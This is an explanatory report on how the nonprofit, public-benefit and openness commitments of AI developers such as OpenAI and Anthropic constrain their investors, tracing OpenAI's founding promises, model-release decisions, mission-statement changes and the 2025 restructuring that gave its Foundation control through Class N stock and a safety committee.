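# Nonprofit and open AI developers: how far their promises bind their backers and affect safety

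## What "nonprofit" and "open" mean for an AI developer

Artificial intelligence (AI) developers differ in whom they answer to and in how much of their work they give away. Several of the best known began with a promise about one or both of these. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, started in 2015 as a nonprofit. Its mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most of the work people do, benefits all of humanity. Anthropic, which seven former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, is a company whose charter states a public purpose. Meta and the French company Mistral have let outsiders download models that cost a lot to train.

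Developing AI can take far more money than donations provide. Microsoft had invested over $13 billion in OpenAI by March 2025, according to *Microsoft Corporation’s partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025), a decision by the Competition and Markets Authority, the British merger regulator. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) puts Anthropic's commitments to future purchases and leases at about $895 billion, nearly all of it for computing and infrastructure. The money comes from backers (donors, founders, investors and suppliers of computing), many of whom want a return, a say in decisions, or both. If an organisation has promised to serve the public or to share its work, what stops its backers from changing that promise when they come to prefer something else?

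Some scholars expect that very little will hold AI developers to their social missions. *Artificial Intelligence Developments in the Law*, in the *Harvard Law Review*, borrows the term "amoral drift" from Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales, who predicted that market pressure and lax law would slowly lead companies to abandon their social missions. Lévesque (2026), in *Public Good or Private Gain?*, compares Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, which have different legal structures, and concludes that all three settle conflicts between mission and money in favour of money. If she is right, the choice of legal form matters much less than the developers suggest. The forms still differ on paper, however, and some of the differences directly affect what a backer can do.

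### The legal forms

A nonprofit may earn money, own companies and pay its staff well, but it may not hand its profits to owners. The law professor Jens Dammann calls this rule the non-distribution constraint in Engadget's *Why OpenAI is trying to untangle its 'bespoke' corporate structure*. Investors cannot buy a share of a nonprofit's profits, so a nonprofit that wants investors has to own a company they can invest in. OpenAI set up such a company in 2019. It capped the first investors' returns at 100 times their investment and reserved anything above the cap for the nonprofit.

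A charity also has a charitable purpose, an aim the law accepts as good for the public, such as education, scientific research or the relief of poverty. Property that people give for such a purpose can form a charitable trust: the law requires whoever holds it to use it for that purpose, even after the original donors and directors have gone. Michael Dorff, another law professor whom Engadget interviewed, applied this principle to OpenAI's plans in early 2025. He argued that control of the company and a claim on the profits from AGI were assets of the nonprofit, and that its board could not simply divest itself of them. A nonprofit can alter its purpose once the original one is defunct, but nobody had yet built safe AGI. The law protects strongly against diverting the assets but less well against reinterpreting the purpose, because one as broad as benefiting humanity gives a board wide discretion.

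Directors of any organisation have a fiduciary duty, a legal duty to act with loyalty and care towards the organisation and its purpose. A charity's directors owe that loyalty to its charitable purpose, while an ordinary company's directors owe it, in practice, to the shareholders. In Delaware, where most large American companies incorporate, directors of ordinary companies may consider workers, customers or the public only so far as this serves the shareholders' financial interests, according to the law firm Cooley's commentary *Court Holds Revlon Duties Don't Apply to PBC in Change-of-Control Transaction* (2026).

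The public benefit corporation (PBC) falls between a nonprofit and an ordinary company, but it is still for-profit and can pay dividends. Delaware created its version in 2013. Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter, directors must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and a specific public benefit named in the charter. Anthropic is a PBC, and since October 2025 so is OpenAI Group, which runs OpenAI's business.

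Few people can enforce the duty to balance. Directors owe no duty to the members of the public whom the charter is meant to benefit, so those people cannot sue over it. Only shareholders who together hold at least 2% of the shares can. If the company is listed on a national stock exchange, shares worth $2 million are enough if that is less than 2%. Two percent of OpenAI Group is worth about $10 billion, based on OpenAI's October 2025 valuation of a 26% stake at about $130 billion. At Anthropic's offer price of $83 a share, $2 million buys about 24,000 shares, and many pension funds could bring a case. The company must also report to its shareholders on the public benefit at least every two years, but it need not publish the report unless its charter or bylaws require that.

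If a shareholder does sue, the legal test is lenient toward the directors. The law treats a balancing decision as proper if the directors were informed and disinterested and if some person of sound judgment would approve the decision. Cooley describes the first ruling to apply this test to a sale of control, given by a Delaware judge on 29 July 2026. MPower Financing, a PBC that lends to international students, was running out of cash. Two of its lenders, who already held about a quarter of its stock, offered emergency funding. In return they received the right to name seven directors, a majority of the board, and the right to convert debt into shares, which would raise their stake to about 85%. Other shareholders sued the directors who had approved the deal.

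In an ordinary company, the judge would have asked whether the directors had sought the best price reasonably available, as required by the *Revlon* duty, named after a 1986 case. He held that this duty cannot apply to directors who must also weigh other interests, but left open whether a milder form of close scrutiny might apply. He dismissed the suit because the shareholders had attacked only the search for better financing and had never alleged that the directors failed to inform themselves about the public benefit or the other people affected.

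The ruling lets the board of an AI developer organized as a PBC turn away a rich bidder it distrusts with much less fear of its own shareholders, but it also protects a board that hands the company to its creditors. PBC status is also not permanent. In 2020 Delaware stopped requiring a supermajority vote to convert into or out of it, so shareholders with an ordinary majority have a large say in whether the public purpose survives.

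OpenAI's history shows why it matters who holds that majority. In December 2024 its board proposed to turn the capped-profit company into a PBC and leave the nonprofit with only as much control as its shares would carry. Dorff told Engadget that the conversion was routine and that the loss of the nonprofit's control was the controversial part. In October 2025 OpenAI made the conversion but left the nonprofit in control. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, appoints all the directors of OpenAI Group and can replace them at any time.

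### Two promises that people confuse

Nonprofit status governs who benefits from an organisation and who makes its decisions. An openness commitment is a public or legal statement that a developer will share research, code or models with outsiders. People often treat the two as one promise, partly because OpenAI's founding texts touched on both.

An AI developer can be nonprofit or open without being both. A nonprofit has controlled OpenAI's business since it began, but OpenAI's flagship models were not available for download at the time of the US Federal Trade Commission staff report *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025). Google is an ordinary for-profit company, but its language model T5 met the strictest common definition of open-source AI.

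A nonprofit board can stop publishing and argue that secrecy serves the mission. A company that publishes because doing so helps its business has no duty to continue when that changes.

### Degrees of release

A developer can keep a model for its own use. More often it sells access, either in an app or through an application programming interface (API), which lets other companies' software send requests to the model and receive answers. The model stays on computers that the developer or its cloud supplier runs, so the developer can refuse a customer, watch for misuse, and change or withdraw the model. FTC staff class such models as closed, even if many people use them.

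Releasing open weights goes much further. The weights are the billions or trillions of numbers that determine a model's output. Once a developer puts them online with the code to run them, anyone can copy the model, run it in private and modify it. The developer cannot recall the copies, so new owners who dislike openness can withhold later models but cannot withdraw one that has already been released.

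Open weights still leave outsiders ignorant of how the developer made the model. The Open Source Initiative, a nonprofit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, published a definition for AI in 2024 that tries to close this gap. Anyone must be free to use the system for any purpose without asking permission, to study it, to modify it, and to share it with or without changes. To make these freedoms usable, the developer must provide:

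- the weights and other parameters;
- the complete code that trained and runs the system, including the code that filtered the data;
- enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system.

The third item was the contentious one because it requires information about the training data but not always the data itself. Developers must share whatever they legally can and say where to find or buy the rest. For data they cannot pass on, such as medical records, a detailed description is enough. Some critics wanted full access to all training data and held that anything less would compromise transparency, security and the ability to reproduce a model. Open Source Initiative's *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0* argues that such a rule would confine open-source AI to a tiny niche, since privacy and copyright law often allow training on data but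 limit its redistribution. The compromise limits outside researchers, who can build something similar to a model without being able to inspect everything the original learned from.

Volunteers tested existing models against the definition before its release. OLMo from the nonprofit institute Ai2, Pythia from the nonprofit research group EleutherAI, and Google's T5 passed. Meta's Llama 2, Mistral's Mixtral, Microsoft's Phi-2 and Grok, from Elon Musk's xAI, failed because they lacked required components or had incompatible legal terms. A few others, including BLOOM and Falcon, would probably have passed with different licences. The Open Source Initiative does not regard these results as certifications, and they cover only models from 2024 or earlier. Still, they show how much ordinary usage differed from the definition, since people commonly called Llama open source.

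The Open Source Initiative's test for open source AI does not include safety, and the organisation treats responsible development as a separate issue. The test requires that people be free to use a system for any purpose, so a licence that forbids dangerous uses disqualifies the model.

### Control, influence and dependence

Company lawyers, merger regulators and journalists mean different things by "control". The term "controlling investor" is clearest if it covers only a backer who can decide who sits on the board or how shareholder votes come out.

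Delaware adopted a statutory definition along these lines in 2025. According to Mirvis (2025), *SB 21’s § 144 and Controlling Stockholders*, a shareholder controls a company if it holds a majority of the votes for directors or has the right to choose directors who command a majority on the board. A holder of at least a third of the votes also qualifies if those votes give it equivalent power and it has authority over the management of the business. Delaware's judges previously decided case by case. They found that Elon Musk controlled Tesla for some purposes with 21.9% of the votes, but that Larry Ellison did not control Oracle with 28.8%. The law professors Marcel Kahan and Edward Rock argue that the older approach still applies alongside the new one. Mirvis disagrees, citing a clause under which only a holder who meets the new criteria counts as a controlling stockholder, and the plain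 wording supports his reading.

The size of an investor's stake is a poor guide to this kind of control. When OpenAI completed its restructuring, Microsoft held roughly 27% of OpenAI Group and the Foundation 26%, yet the Foundation appoints every director. Amazon and Google each own more than $100 billion of Anthropic at its offer price, but under the definition above its controlling investors are its seven founders. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* reports that the company's strategic partners have minimal voting rights. The founders jointly cast 50.1% of the general shareholder vote, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has no financial stake, elects four of the seven directors.

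A backer without votes can still have influence through contractual rights to be consulted, to receive a product first, or to be the only supplier. In at least one of the partnerships FTC staff examined, the developer could not release a new model on its own before launching it on its partner's cloud service. Such a term gives the partner some control over when the developer releases models, regardless of what the developer's board thinks.

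A developer that has nowhere else to get money or computing will take its supplier's wishes seriously, even if the supplier has no formal right over it. According to the CLS Blue Sky Blog (2026), US Supreme Court decisions in 1937 and 1939 counted financial dependence and contract rights among the possible sources of control. Common Wealth's *Dynamics of Corporate Governance Beyond Ownership in AI* applies the phrase "control beyond ownership" to the cloud businesses of Amazon, Microsoft and Google.

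British merger law puts all of this on one scale of control, which rises from material influence over a company's policy, to the practical ability to determine that policy, to a controlling interest. The Competition and Markets Authority used the scale to judge Microsoft's position at OpenAI after November 2023, when the nonprofit's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, without warning Microsoft and took him back four days later. Microsoft had no right to appoint a director, but the regulator found that it had a high level of material influence because of its money, its computing and its rights to OpenAI's technology. The regulator did not find that Microsoft determined OpenAI's policy, partly because OpenAI had recently become less reliant on Microsoft for computing. That reasoning implies that a developer's dependence on a backer can change without any change to its charter or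 shareholdings.

### The main organisations

The table gives the position in late 2026 except where an entry carries an earlier date.

| Organisation | Founding form | Present form | Main backers | What it releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Nonprofit, 2015 | Nonprofit (OpenAI Foundation) that controls a PBC (OpenAI Group) | Microsoft (about 27% in October 2025); SoftBank, Nvidia and Thrive Capital among other investors | Flagship models through apps and an API |
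| Anthropic | For-profit company, 2021 | PBC on the Nasdaq exchange since November 2026 | Its founders, Amazon, Google | Claude models through apps, its own API and the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft |
| Google | Ordinary company | Ordinary company, part of Alphabet | Public shareholders | Flagship models through apps and an API; the older T5 as open-source AI |
| Meta | Ordinary company | Ordinary company | Public shareholders | Weights of Llama models (2024) |
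| Mistral | For-profit company | For-profit company | Private investors; Microsoft as a partner (2024) | Weights of models such as Mixtral (2024) |
| xAI | For-profit company | Part of SpaceX, which listed its shares in June 2026 | Elon Musk, SpaceX's shareholders | Grok through apps and an API; weights of some earlier versions |
| Ai2 | Nonprofit | Nonprofit | Its founder, Paul Allen, and other donors | OLMo as open-source AI (2024) |
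| EleutherAI | Volunteer group | Nonprofit | Donors | Pythia as open-source AI (2024) |

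## What OpenAI promised about openness

Between 2015 and 2018, OpenAI made several promises of openness to state officials, the tax authority, possible recruits and the public. Some of them committed it to far more than others. Its founders were more guarded in private than in most of what they published.

### The founding documents

OpenAI's promise with the most legal weight is in its certificate of incorporation, which sets the charitable purpose that a nonprofit's directors must serve. OpenAI filed the certificate in Delaware on 8 December 2015 and later attached a copy to its *Initial Registration Form* (2017) for California's registry of charities. The corporation's stated purpose was to fund the research, development and distribution of AI technology. The technology would benefit the public, and the corporation would "seek to open source technology for the public benefit when applicable".

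"Seek to" makes this a duty to try. The certificate doesn't define "when applicable", which could mean when a technology is suitable for release, when a release would benefit the public, or whenever the directors see fit.

The certificate also irrevocably dedicated OpenAI's property to this purpose, but that gave the openness clause little force because the purpose could be changed. Under the bylaws, the directors were the corporation's only members, and the members voted on amendments to the certificate, while donors had no vote.

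OpenAI announced itself publicly three days after the filing. On the morning of the filing, Elon Musk, one of its two co-chairs, had written to the other, Sam Altman, that "the whole point of this release is to attract top talent". The message is in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a collection of emails made public through Musk's later lawsuit and OpenAI's replies to it. Musk and Altman each drafted an opening that morning, and both wrote of disseminating AI technology "as broadly as possible". In the published version, AI was to be "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely", so someone added a safety condition in the last three days of drafting. *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015) reproduced that wording the same day, and MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) also quotes it. In the copy now on OpenAI's website,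 the phrase ends at "as possible", without the safety condition.

Further down, OpenAI (2015) made two practical commitments. It said it would "strongly" encourage researchers to publish their work as papers, blog posts or code, and that it would share any patents with the world. The first commitment left researchers and their managers to decide whether to publish. The patent pledge was firmer but covered little of what matters in AI, since a developer can keep its weights and training methods secret without patenting anything.

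OpenAI made its least qualified promise of openness to the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax authority, when it applied for tax exemption in September 2016. ABC News' *Documents show OpenAI's long journey from nonprofit to $157B valued company* quotes the application. OpenAI wrote that it would regularly release its results and "share software it has developed with the world under open source software licenses", and that it had no plans to develop commercial products or enter joint ventures with for-profit organisations. It did not qualify these statements with "when applicable" or mention safety. But they described OpenAI's plans, which a charity may change. Andrew Steinberg, a nonprofit lawyer interviewed for the article, said that OpenAI had to report such changes in its annual tax returns and had done so.

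### Shared science or shared benefits

Eight months before that application, the founders had agreed not to share everything forever. On 2 January 2016, a correspondent whose name is blacked out warned Musk that open-sourcing AI would not solve the safety problem and might increase the danger. The correspondent linked to a December 2015 blog post about whether AI should be open. Musk forwarded the message to his colleagues.

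Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research director, replied by supposing that AI would at some point improve itself very fast, which he called a hard takeoff, and that a safe AI would be harder to build than an unsafe one. If OpenAI had published everything, an unscrupulous person with an overwhelming amount of hardware could then skip the work of making it safe and build an unsafe one. So as AI came closer, he wrote, "it will make sense to start being less open". The "Open" in the name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it was built, but it was "totally OK to not share the science". He added in brackets that sharing everything was still the right strategy in the short and possibly the medium term "for recruitment purposes". Musk replied "Yup" five minutes later.

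Greg Brockman, the chief technology officer, took the same position that March when a fact-checker from *Wired* asked whether OpenAI was giving away all its research. He wrote in a draft answer that this was the best approach for now, but that it might later be better not to share a dangerous technology immediately. In every case, he wrote, OpenAI would be "giving away all the benefits of all of our research". He sent the draft to Musk, who approved it.

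"Open" could therefore mean sharing either the science or its benefits. Sharing the science requires OpenAI to publish papers, code and weights, and anyone can check whether it has. Under the second meaning, OpenAI may keep all of these to itself as long as people gain from what it builds. OpenAI has used the second meaning to defend itself since Musk sued. In a 2024 blog post, it cited a free version of its AI that hundreds of millions of people used, and Albania's use of its tools to speed up the country's entry into the European Union.

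The public documents of 2015 and 2016 fit a promise to share the science much better than a promise to share only the gains. An open-source licence shares the technology itself, so it would be an odd thing to promise the IRS if the plan was only to share the gains. The emails seriously weaken any claim that Musk was deceived, and *OpenAI reveals emails showing Elon Musk backed its plans* (Metz and Ghaffary, 2024) reports that OpenAI published them for that reason. They don't weaken the same claim about other donors, recruits or the public, who had not read them.

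Sharing benefits is also a very weak standard. A company that offers a free product and charges for a better one meets it, and so would most large internet companies.

OpenAI made the private understanding public in 2018 in its Charter, which set out the principles it would follow in pursuing its mission. The Charter said that OpenAI was publishing most of its AI research but expected that "safety and security concerns will reduce our traditional publishing in the future", and that sharing research on safety, policy and standards would become more important. Anyone who joined or funded OpenAI after that had been warned that it expected to publish less.

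OpenAI did not specify in the Charter what would trigger the reduction in publishing, how danger would be measured or who would be consulted. This vagueness was a choice, because the Charter is fairly exact elsewhere. For example, OpenAI promised to stop competing with, and start assisting, any safety-conscious project that came close to building AGI first, and gave a better-than-even chance of success within two years as a typical trigger.

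### From GPT-2 to GPT-4

OpenAI first withheld a major model on safety grounds in February 2019. The model, GPT-2, was a language model with 1.5 billion parameters that wrote unusually coherent text for its time, and OpenAI feared that people would use it to mass-produce spam and false news. It published a much smaller version, then larger ones in stages, and released the full weights in November, when it had found no strong evidence of misuse. The safety exception worked well in this case because OpenAI named a danger, looked for signs of it and then published. Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, calls the worry "misplaced" in retrospect but credits it with leading OpenAI to what he calls iterative deployment, the gradual release of more capable systems so that society can adapt to each.

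GPT-3 followed in 2020 with 175 billion parameters. OpenAI published a paper describing the model but did not release the weights, and instead offered access through an API. In its *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for that year, OpenAI reported that it had admitted "select, approved developers" and reviewed every app before it went live. The API also let OpenAI charge for each request, and OpenAI said at the time that the income would help pay for its research.

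In 2019 Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI's new for-profit company. In September 2020 OpenAI gave Microsoft an exclusive licence to GPT-3, which included access to the underlying model, while everyone else could only send requests to the API. In its founding certificate, OpenAI had spoken of opening its technology to the public. A safety argument can explain why OpenAI did not release GPT-3 to everyone, and perhaps why it trusted one large company more than thousands of strangers, but not why that company was also its largest investor.

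With GPT-4, in March 2023, OpenAI stopped sharing the science as well. The "GPT-4 Technical Report" left out the model's size, hardware, training data and training method, citing the competitive landscape and the safety implications of such models. The Charter had mentioned safety and security as grounds for publishing less, but not competition. OpenAI could argue that the Charter also committed it to stay at the cutting edge of AI capabilities, because it believed it could not otherwise influence how AGI turned out. By that argument, anything that helps a rival harms the mission, so the exception covers almost any secret a business would want to keep.

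### Releasing a model to deter competitors

Commercial motives can also favour openness. On 1 October 2022, two months before the launch of ChatGPT, Altman wrote to OpenAI's board about its open-source strategy. The email came out at the 2026 trial of Musk's lawsuit, and Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about language models, reproduces the main passage. Altman wanted to build a model about as capable as GPT-3 that could run on consumer hardware, and to release it soon, "before Stability or someone else does". Stability AI had made its image generator, Stable Diffusion, available for download that August. Altman expected the release to discourage others from publishing similarly powerful models. He also wrote that it "makes it harder for new efforts to get funded".

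A start-up that wants to train a model at the level of GPT-3 has to convince investors that customers will pay for it. If an equally good model is free, few customers will pay, and investors will stay away. OpenAI would have lost little by giving such a model away, because it had already trained GPT-4 and would soon be selling something much better that its rivals could not hope to build.

Other OpenAI leaders had similar views. TechYes reproduces text messages from 2022, taken from the trial evidence, in which Sutskever worried that OpenAI was treating open source as a "side show" and not going far enough "to really hurt stability". Mira Murati, another senior executive, wanted to bring the technology to as many people as possible, and in the same message mentioned the chance of "maintaining lead, reducing competition".

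This passage is strong evidence of motive but weak evidence of what OpenAI did, since Altman was making a proposal and OpenAI did not release the weights of a new language model until 2025. The passage is also short, and the board may have heard other reasons when it met. Somebody who thinks powerful open models are dangerous might welcome a plan that leads to fewer of them. But that defence does not cover the remark about funding, because investors who lose interest in new AI developers also lose interest in the careful ones, including those that would never have released their weights.

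If OpenAI had gone ahead, it would have complied with the letter of its 2015 certificate by open-sourcing a technology for anyone to use. A release alone is therefore poor evidence that a developer is putting the public before its backers. The email also casts doubt on the earlier secrecy, because if Altman was willing in 2022 to give away a model as capable as GPT-3, danger was probably no longer the main reason for keeping GPT-3 closed.

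### Changes to the purpose and the mission statement

By then OpenAI had dropped the clause about open source. It amended its certificate in April 2020, and its purpose became "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity", as quoted in Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*. Few people seem to have noticed. Almost four years later, three specialists in nonprofit law, Aprill, Loui and Horwitz (2024), still gave the 2015 clause as OpenAI's purpose in *Board Control of a Charity's Subsidiaries*, citing the certificate on file in California.

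In the San Francisco Foundation's *Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), a coalition of nonprofits, foundations and labour leaders attacked the amendment. They argued that OpenAI had dropped the commitment in order to increase profits, and that it could not lawfully use assets donated under the old purpose to pursue the new one. They also conceded that there is "reason for concern about open source AI". In a letter to California's attorney general the next month, apparently in response, OpenAI (2025) complained of "serious misconceptions" about its charitable focus and commitment to its founding principles.

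OpenAI opened its API two months after the amendment and licensed GPT-3 to Microsoft three months after that, which fits the petitioners' account of the motive. The timing also fits an innocent explanation, because OpenAI had already used the same sentence to describe its mission in the Charter two years before the amendment.

OpenAI also has to describe its mission in its annual tax return. In *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement*, Willison (2026) compared the returns for 2016 to 2024 and found six different wordings.

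| Tax years | Sharing | Safety | Financial return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016–2017 | Wants to "openly share our plans and capabilities"; benefits spread as widely as possible | Wants to help the world build "safe AI technology" | "Unconstrained" by a need for it |
| 2018–2020 | Benefits spread as widely as possible | As before | As before |
| 2021 | As before | Will itself develop and "responsibly deploy" safe AI | As before |
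| 2022–2023 | As before | Adds that the AI "safely benefits humanity" | As before |
| 2024 | AGI benefits "all of humanity" | No mention | No mention |

The last change attracted the most criticism. Alnoor Ebrahim, a scholar of nonprofit accountability at Tufts University, spotted it and wrote in The Conversation that OpenAI was making profits a higher priority than safety. He argued that it would be hard to hold the board accountable for safety if the mission does not mention it. *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026) quotes OpenAI's explanation that "the words and approach changed to serve the same goal".

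Ebrahim is right that a board is easier to hold to a written duty, but the loss of "safely" changed less than the headlines suggested. The word had been in the mission line for only two years, although earlier returns referred to safe AI. The legal purpose in the 2015 certificate did not mention safety. The 2020 version mentions it only after the sentence about benefiting humanity, in a list of things the corporation may do, such as supporting research on safety policy and efforts to distribute the technology safely. OpenAI still used "safely" in another part of its *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2024, when describing the creation of its Safety and Security Committee.

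The other deletion may be more revealing. In every tax filing from 2016 to 2023, OpenAI had called itself unconstrained by a need to generate financial return. Altman signed the first filing without that phrase on 17 November 2025, three weeks after the recapitalization gave investors ordinary shares with no cap on their profits. By then, the phrase would have been hard to defend as a description of the whole enterprise.

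### Why the wording constrained so little

OpenAI promised to seek and encourage openness, and to share when applicable. An organisation can sincerely do all of that and still publish very little. OpenAI set no timetable, so it could not be late in releasing GPT-3 or GPT-4. If it had promised in 2015 to publish the weights of every model within two years of training it, a judge, journalist or donor could have said exactly when it broke its word, which nobody can do with the promises it made.

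OpenAI's promise also didn't name anyone to whom it owed anything. The beneficiary was the public, or humanity, so no university or rival laboratory could claim a particular set of model weights. The directors could change any wording that was still inconvenient, and they did so in 2020.

The safety exception did the most to weaken the promise, because OpenAI alone decided when it applied. OpenAI set no standard of evidence and had no duty to give reasons or review its decisions. From 2019 it also had investors who stood to gain from secrecy. Outsiders cannot tell whether a model was withheld because it is dangerous or because it is valuable, and the most capable models tend to be both. A backer who wanted OpenAI to stop publishing could get that result without a broken promise if the directors sincerely believed that secrecy was safer.

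OpenAI's defenders can rightly reply that a promise of openness without a safety exception would have been reckless. Developers cannot take back model weights once they have published them, and in 2015 no one knew what the models of 2025 would be able to do. An organisation that had promised to publish everything might have had to choose between breaking that promise and giving people the means to do serious harm. Even the petitioners who accused OpenAI of betraying its purpose did not claim that open release is always safe.

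But the developer does not have to be the only judge of when an exception applies. OpenAI could have agreed to explain each decision to withhold a model, to review it after a year, or to publish once others had released something equally capable. It did roughly this voluntarily with GPT-2. In November 2015 Altman told Musk that the bylaws would require the board's consent before the release of any technology that might compromise the safety of humanity. He suggested no matching rule for decisions to keep something secret, and none of the headings in the bylaws that OpenAI filed in 2017 refers to the consent rule.

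Perhaps a small laboratory could not have written sensible rules so early, and detailed ones would have aged badly. In his 2026 principles, Altman similarly argues that OpenAI must be ready to update its positions as it learns more. He promises to be transparent about when, how and why its principles change. He also wants to put truly general AI in the hands of as many people as possible, but the principles do not commit OpenAI to publishing research or weights.

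## Who appoints and removes the directors

OpenAI's founding promises left so much to its directors' judgment that it matters a great deal who chooses the directors. The nonprofit has always had that power, but how much its own board can decide about the business changed in October 2025.

### From running the business to choosing who runs it

OpenAI's capped-profit business began in 2019 as a limited partnership and later became a limited liability company (LLC). Both forms let the owners divide power by agreement almost as they like, and OpenAI's agreements put the nonprofit in charge of management. The nonprofit's board could make any decision for the business, including dismissing the chief executive or withholding a product, and it had to put the charitable mission ahead of investors' returns.

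The board used this authority in November 2023, when it dismissed Sam Altman. According to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes*, Microsoft, venture capitalists and OpenAI's staff, who held valuable equity, pressed for his return, and two of the directors who had dismissed him resigned when he came back. The directors had the legal right to dismiss him, but they could not run the company without its investors and staff.

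Under OpenAI's December 2024 plan, the nonprofit would have given up this authority and hired its own staff to do charitable work in health care, education and science. It would have kept a minority stake, which press reports valued at about $30 billion. Not For Private Gain, a group of former OpenAI employees and legal advocates, objected in an open letter to the attorneys general of California and Delaware. It argued that control was central to the nonprofit's charitable purpose, so the directors would breach their duty by giving it up.

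OpenAI reversed course in May 2025, after talks with both attorneys general. It announced that the nonprofit would continue to oversee and control the for-profit company, and said, "That will not change."

But "control" could mean several things. A nonprofit that manages a business makes the decisions itself, while one that only appoints the managers depends on what they choose to do and what the law lets them consider. Not For Private Gain replied that the directors of a PBC would no longer have to put the mission above everything else unless the new company's certificate of incorporation required it.

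The October 2025 outcome fell between the old structure and the December plan. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, no longer manages the business but appoints the board that does. It kept a special say over safety but gave up its claim to all profits above the investors' cap and its reserved authority over AGI. In exchange, its ordinary stake rose from about 2%, according to a 2023 press estimate, to 26%. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) calls the result a substantial improvement on the December plan but a significant downgrade from the nonprofit's earlier control, which seems fair. It is harder to judge whether the Foundation got a good price for what it gave up, because OpenAI had not disclosed the details of the caps it was removing.

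### What the Class N stock gives the Foundation

The main terms are in the California memorandum, which the California Attorney General (2025) agreed with the nonprofit on 27 October 2025, the day before the recapitalization. The Foundation holds a special class of shares in OpenAI Group, the Class N stock. As long as it does, it alone appoints OpenAI Group's directors, and it can remove them. OpenAI Group also needs its written approval to:

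- amend the company's corporate governance guidelines;
- change the article of its certificate that states the mission;
- sell the company or its material assets;
- issue more Class N stock;
- create other shares that can vote for directors, with an exception for some shares issued in acquisitions;
- change the certificate or bylaws in a way that harms the Class N holder disproportionately.

Most of these approvals prevent investors from bypassing the Foundation's right to appoint directors. Without them, an investor who could not outvote the Foundation might persuade the company to issue new voting shares or to merge into another company with different rules.

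The list does not cover budgets, borrowing, computing contracts, lobbying or the choice of chief executive, all of which the nonprofit's board could decide when it managed the LLC. If the Foundation disagrees with such a decision, it has to persuade OpenAI Group's directors or replace them.

OpenAI made its chief executive harder to dismiss in October 2025, when it adopted bylaws requiring the votes of two thirds of OpenAI Group's non-employee directors. Previously, a simple majority of the nonprofit's board was enough. Shopifreaks' *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025* (2026) attributes this finding to David Schizer, a Columbia law professor who testified for Elon Musk. On a board with nine non-employee directors, for example, dismissing Altman would take six votes instead of five, so four directors could block it. The Foundation could in principle replace those four first, but that would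 take a much more open conflict than a single vote.

The memorandum also makes OpenAI Group's mission identical to the Foundation's and requires it to publish the 2018 Charter as its principles for carrying out that mission. Not For Private Gain points out that the Charter's promise to assist a safety-conscious rival that gets close to AGI first is not in OpenAI Group's certificate, where it would bind the company more firmly.

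The Foundation can give up its Class N stock if its own board decides to. It must give California's attorney general at least 21 days' written notice before it consents to a change of control, a change of OpenAI Group's mission or a material cut in the Class N rights. The attorney general can hire experts to review the proposal at the Foundation's expense. The memorandum does not give the attorney general a veto, so the notice mainly gives the attorney general time to object or go to court. Delaware's conditions on control are nearly the same and also include advance notice of significant changes in governance, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

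A stock market listing would be an obvious time for such a change, since new investors may ask for simpler voting rules, although nothing in the memorandum ends the Class N rights when the company goes public. Not For Private Gain (2026) found in September that OpenAI Group had not amended its certificate since the recapitalization, and asked OpenAI to confirm that the Class N rights would survive a listing. OpenAI has since postponed its listing and raised private money instead, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI completes $11 billion portion of funding at $1.25 trillion value*.

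### Who decides about safety and security

In most matters, OpenAI Group's directors have the usual PBC duty to balance interests, but on safety and security issues the company's certificate requires them to consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests.

If testers found a weakness in a model ready for release, and fixing it would cost the company a billion dollars in lost sales, an ordinary PBC's directors could weigh that loss against the danger. OpenAI Group's directors are not allowed to count it as a loss to shareholders. They could still argue that the mission needs the money, such as to pay for research or to stay ahead of a less careful rival. The mission is broad enough to support many such arguments, so the rule excludes profit as a goal much more clearly than as a means.

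The rule's effect also depends heavily on which decisions count as safety and security decisions. The rule covers everything the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) does, and the OpenAI Group board's decisions on the same subjects. A decision to release a model clearly qualifies, but lobbying against a safety law might not, and Not For Private Gain criticizes the rule for not explicitly covering it. As of September 2026, OpenAI had not publicly explained which decisions it counts as safety and security decisions.

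The SSC is a committee of the Foundation's board, so it owes its loyalty to the Foundation. It can require OpenAI Group to reduce a risk, and it can halt a model's release even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. A contract between the Foundation and OpenAI Group gives the committee the right to approve the company's actions on safety and security. The nonprofit's board set out the committee's full authority in a resolution passed on 15 September 2024, which OpenAI has kept private. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified in May 2026 that the committee had twice formally asked for models to be delayed.

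Kolter is barred from sitting on OpenAI Group's board, but he can attend all its meetings and receives the same information as its directors. This access helps the committee learn about releases it may need to stop. The memorandum does not bar the other committee members from the board, so most of the committee could be directors of the company they oversee.

OpenAI Group must also give the Foundation reasonable access to its staff, research and models without charge, and the Foundation's board decides what is reasonable if the two disagree. A committee that lacks engineers or computing power could therefore get them if the Foundation's directors ask.

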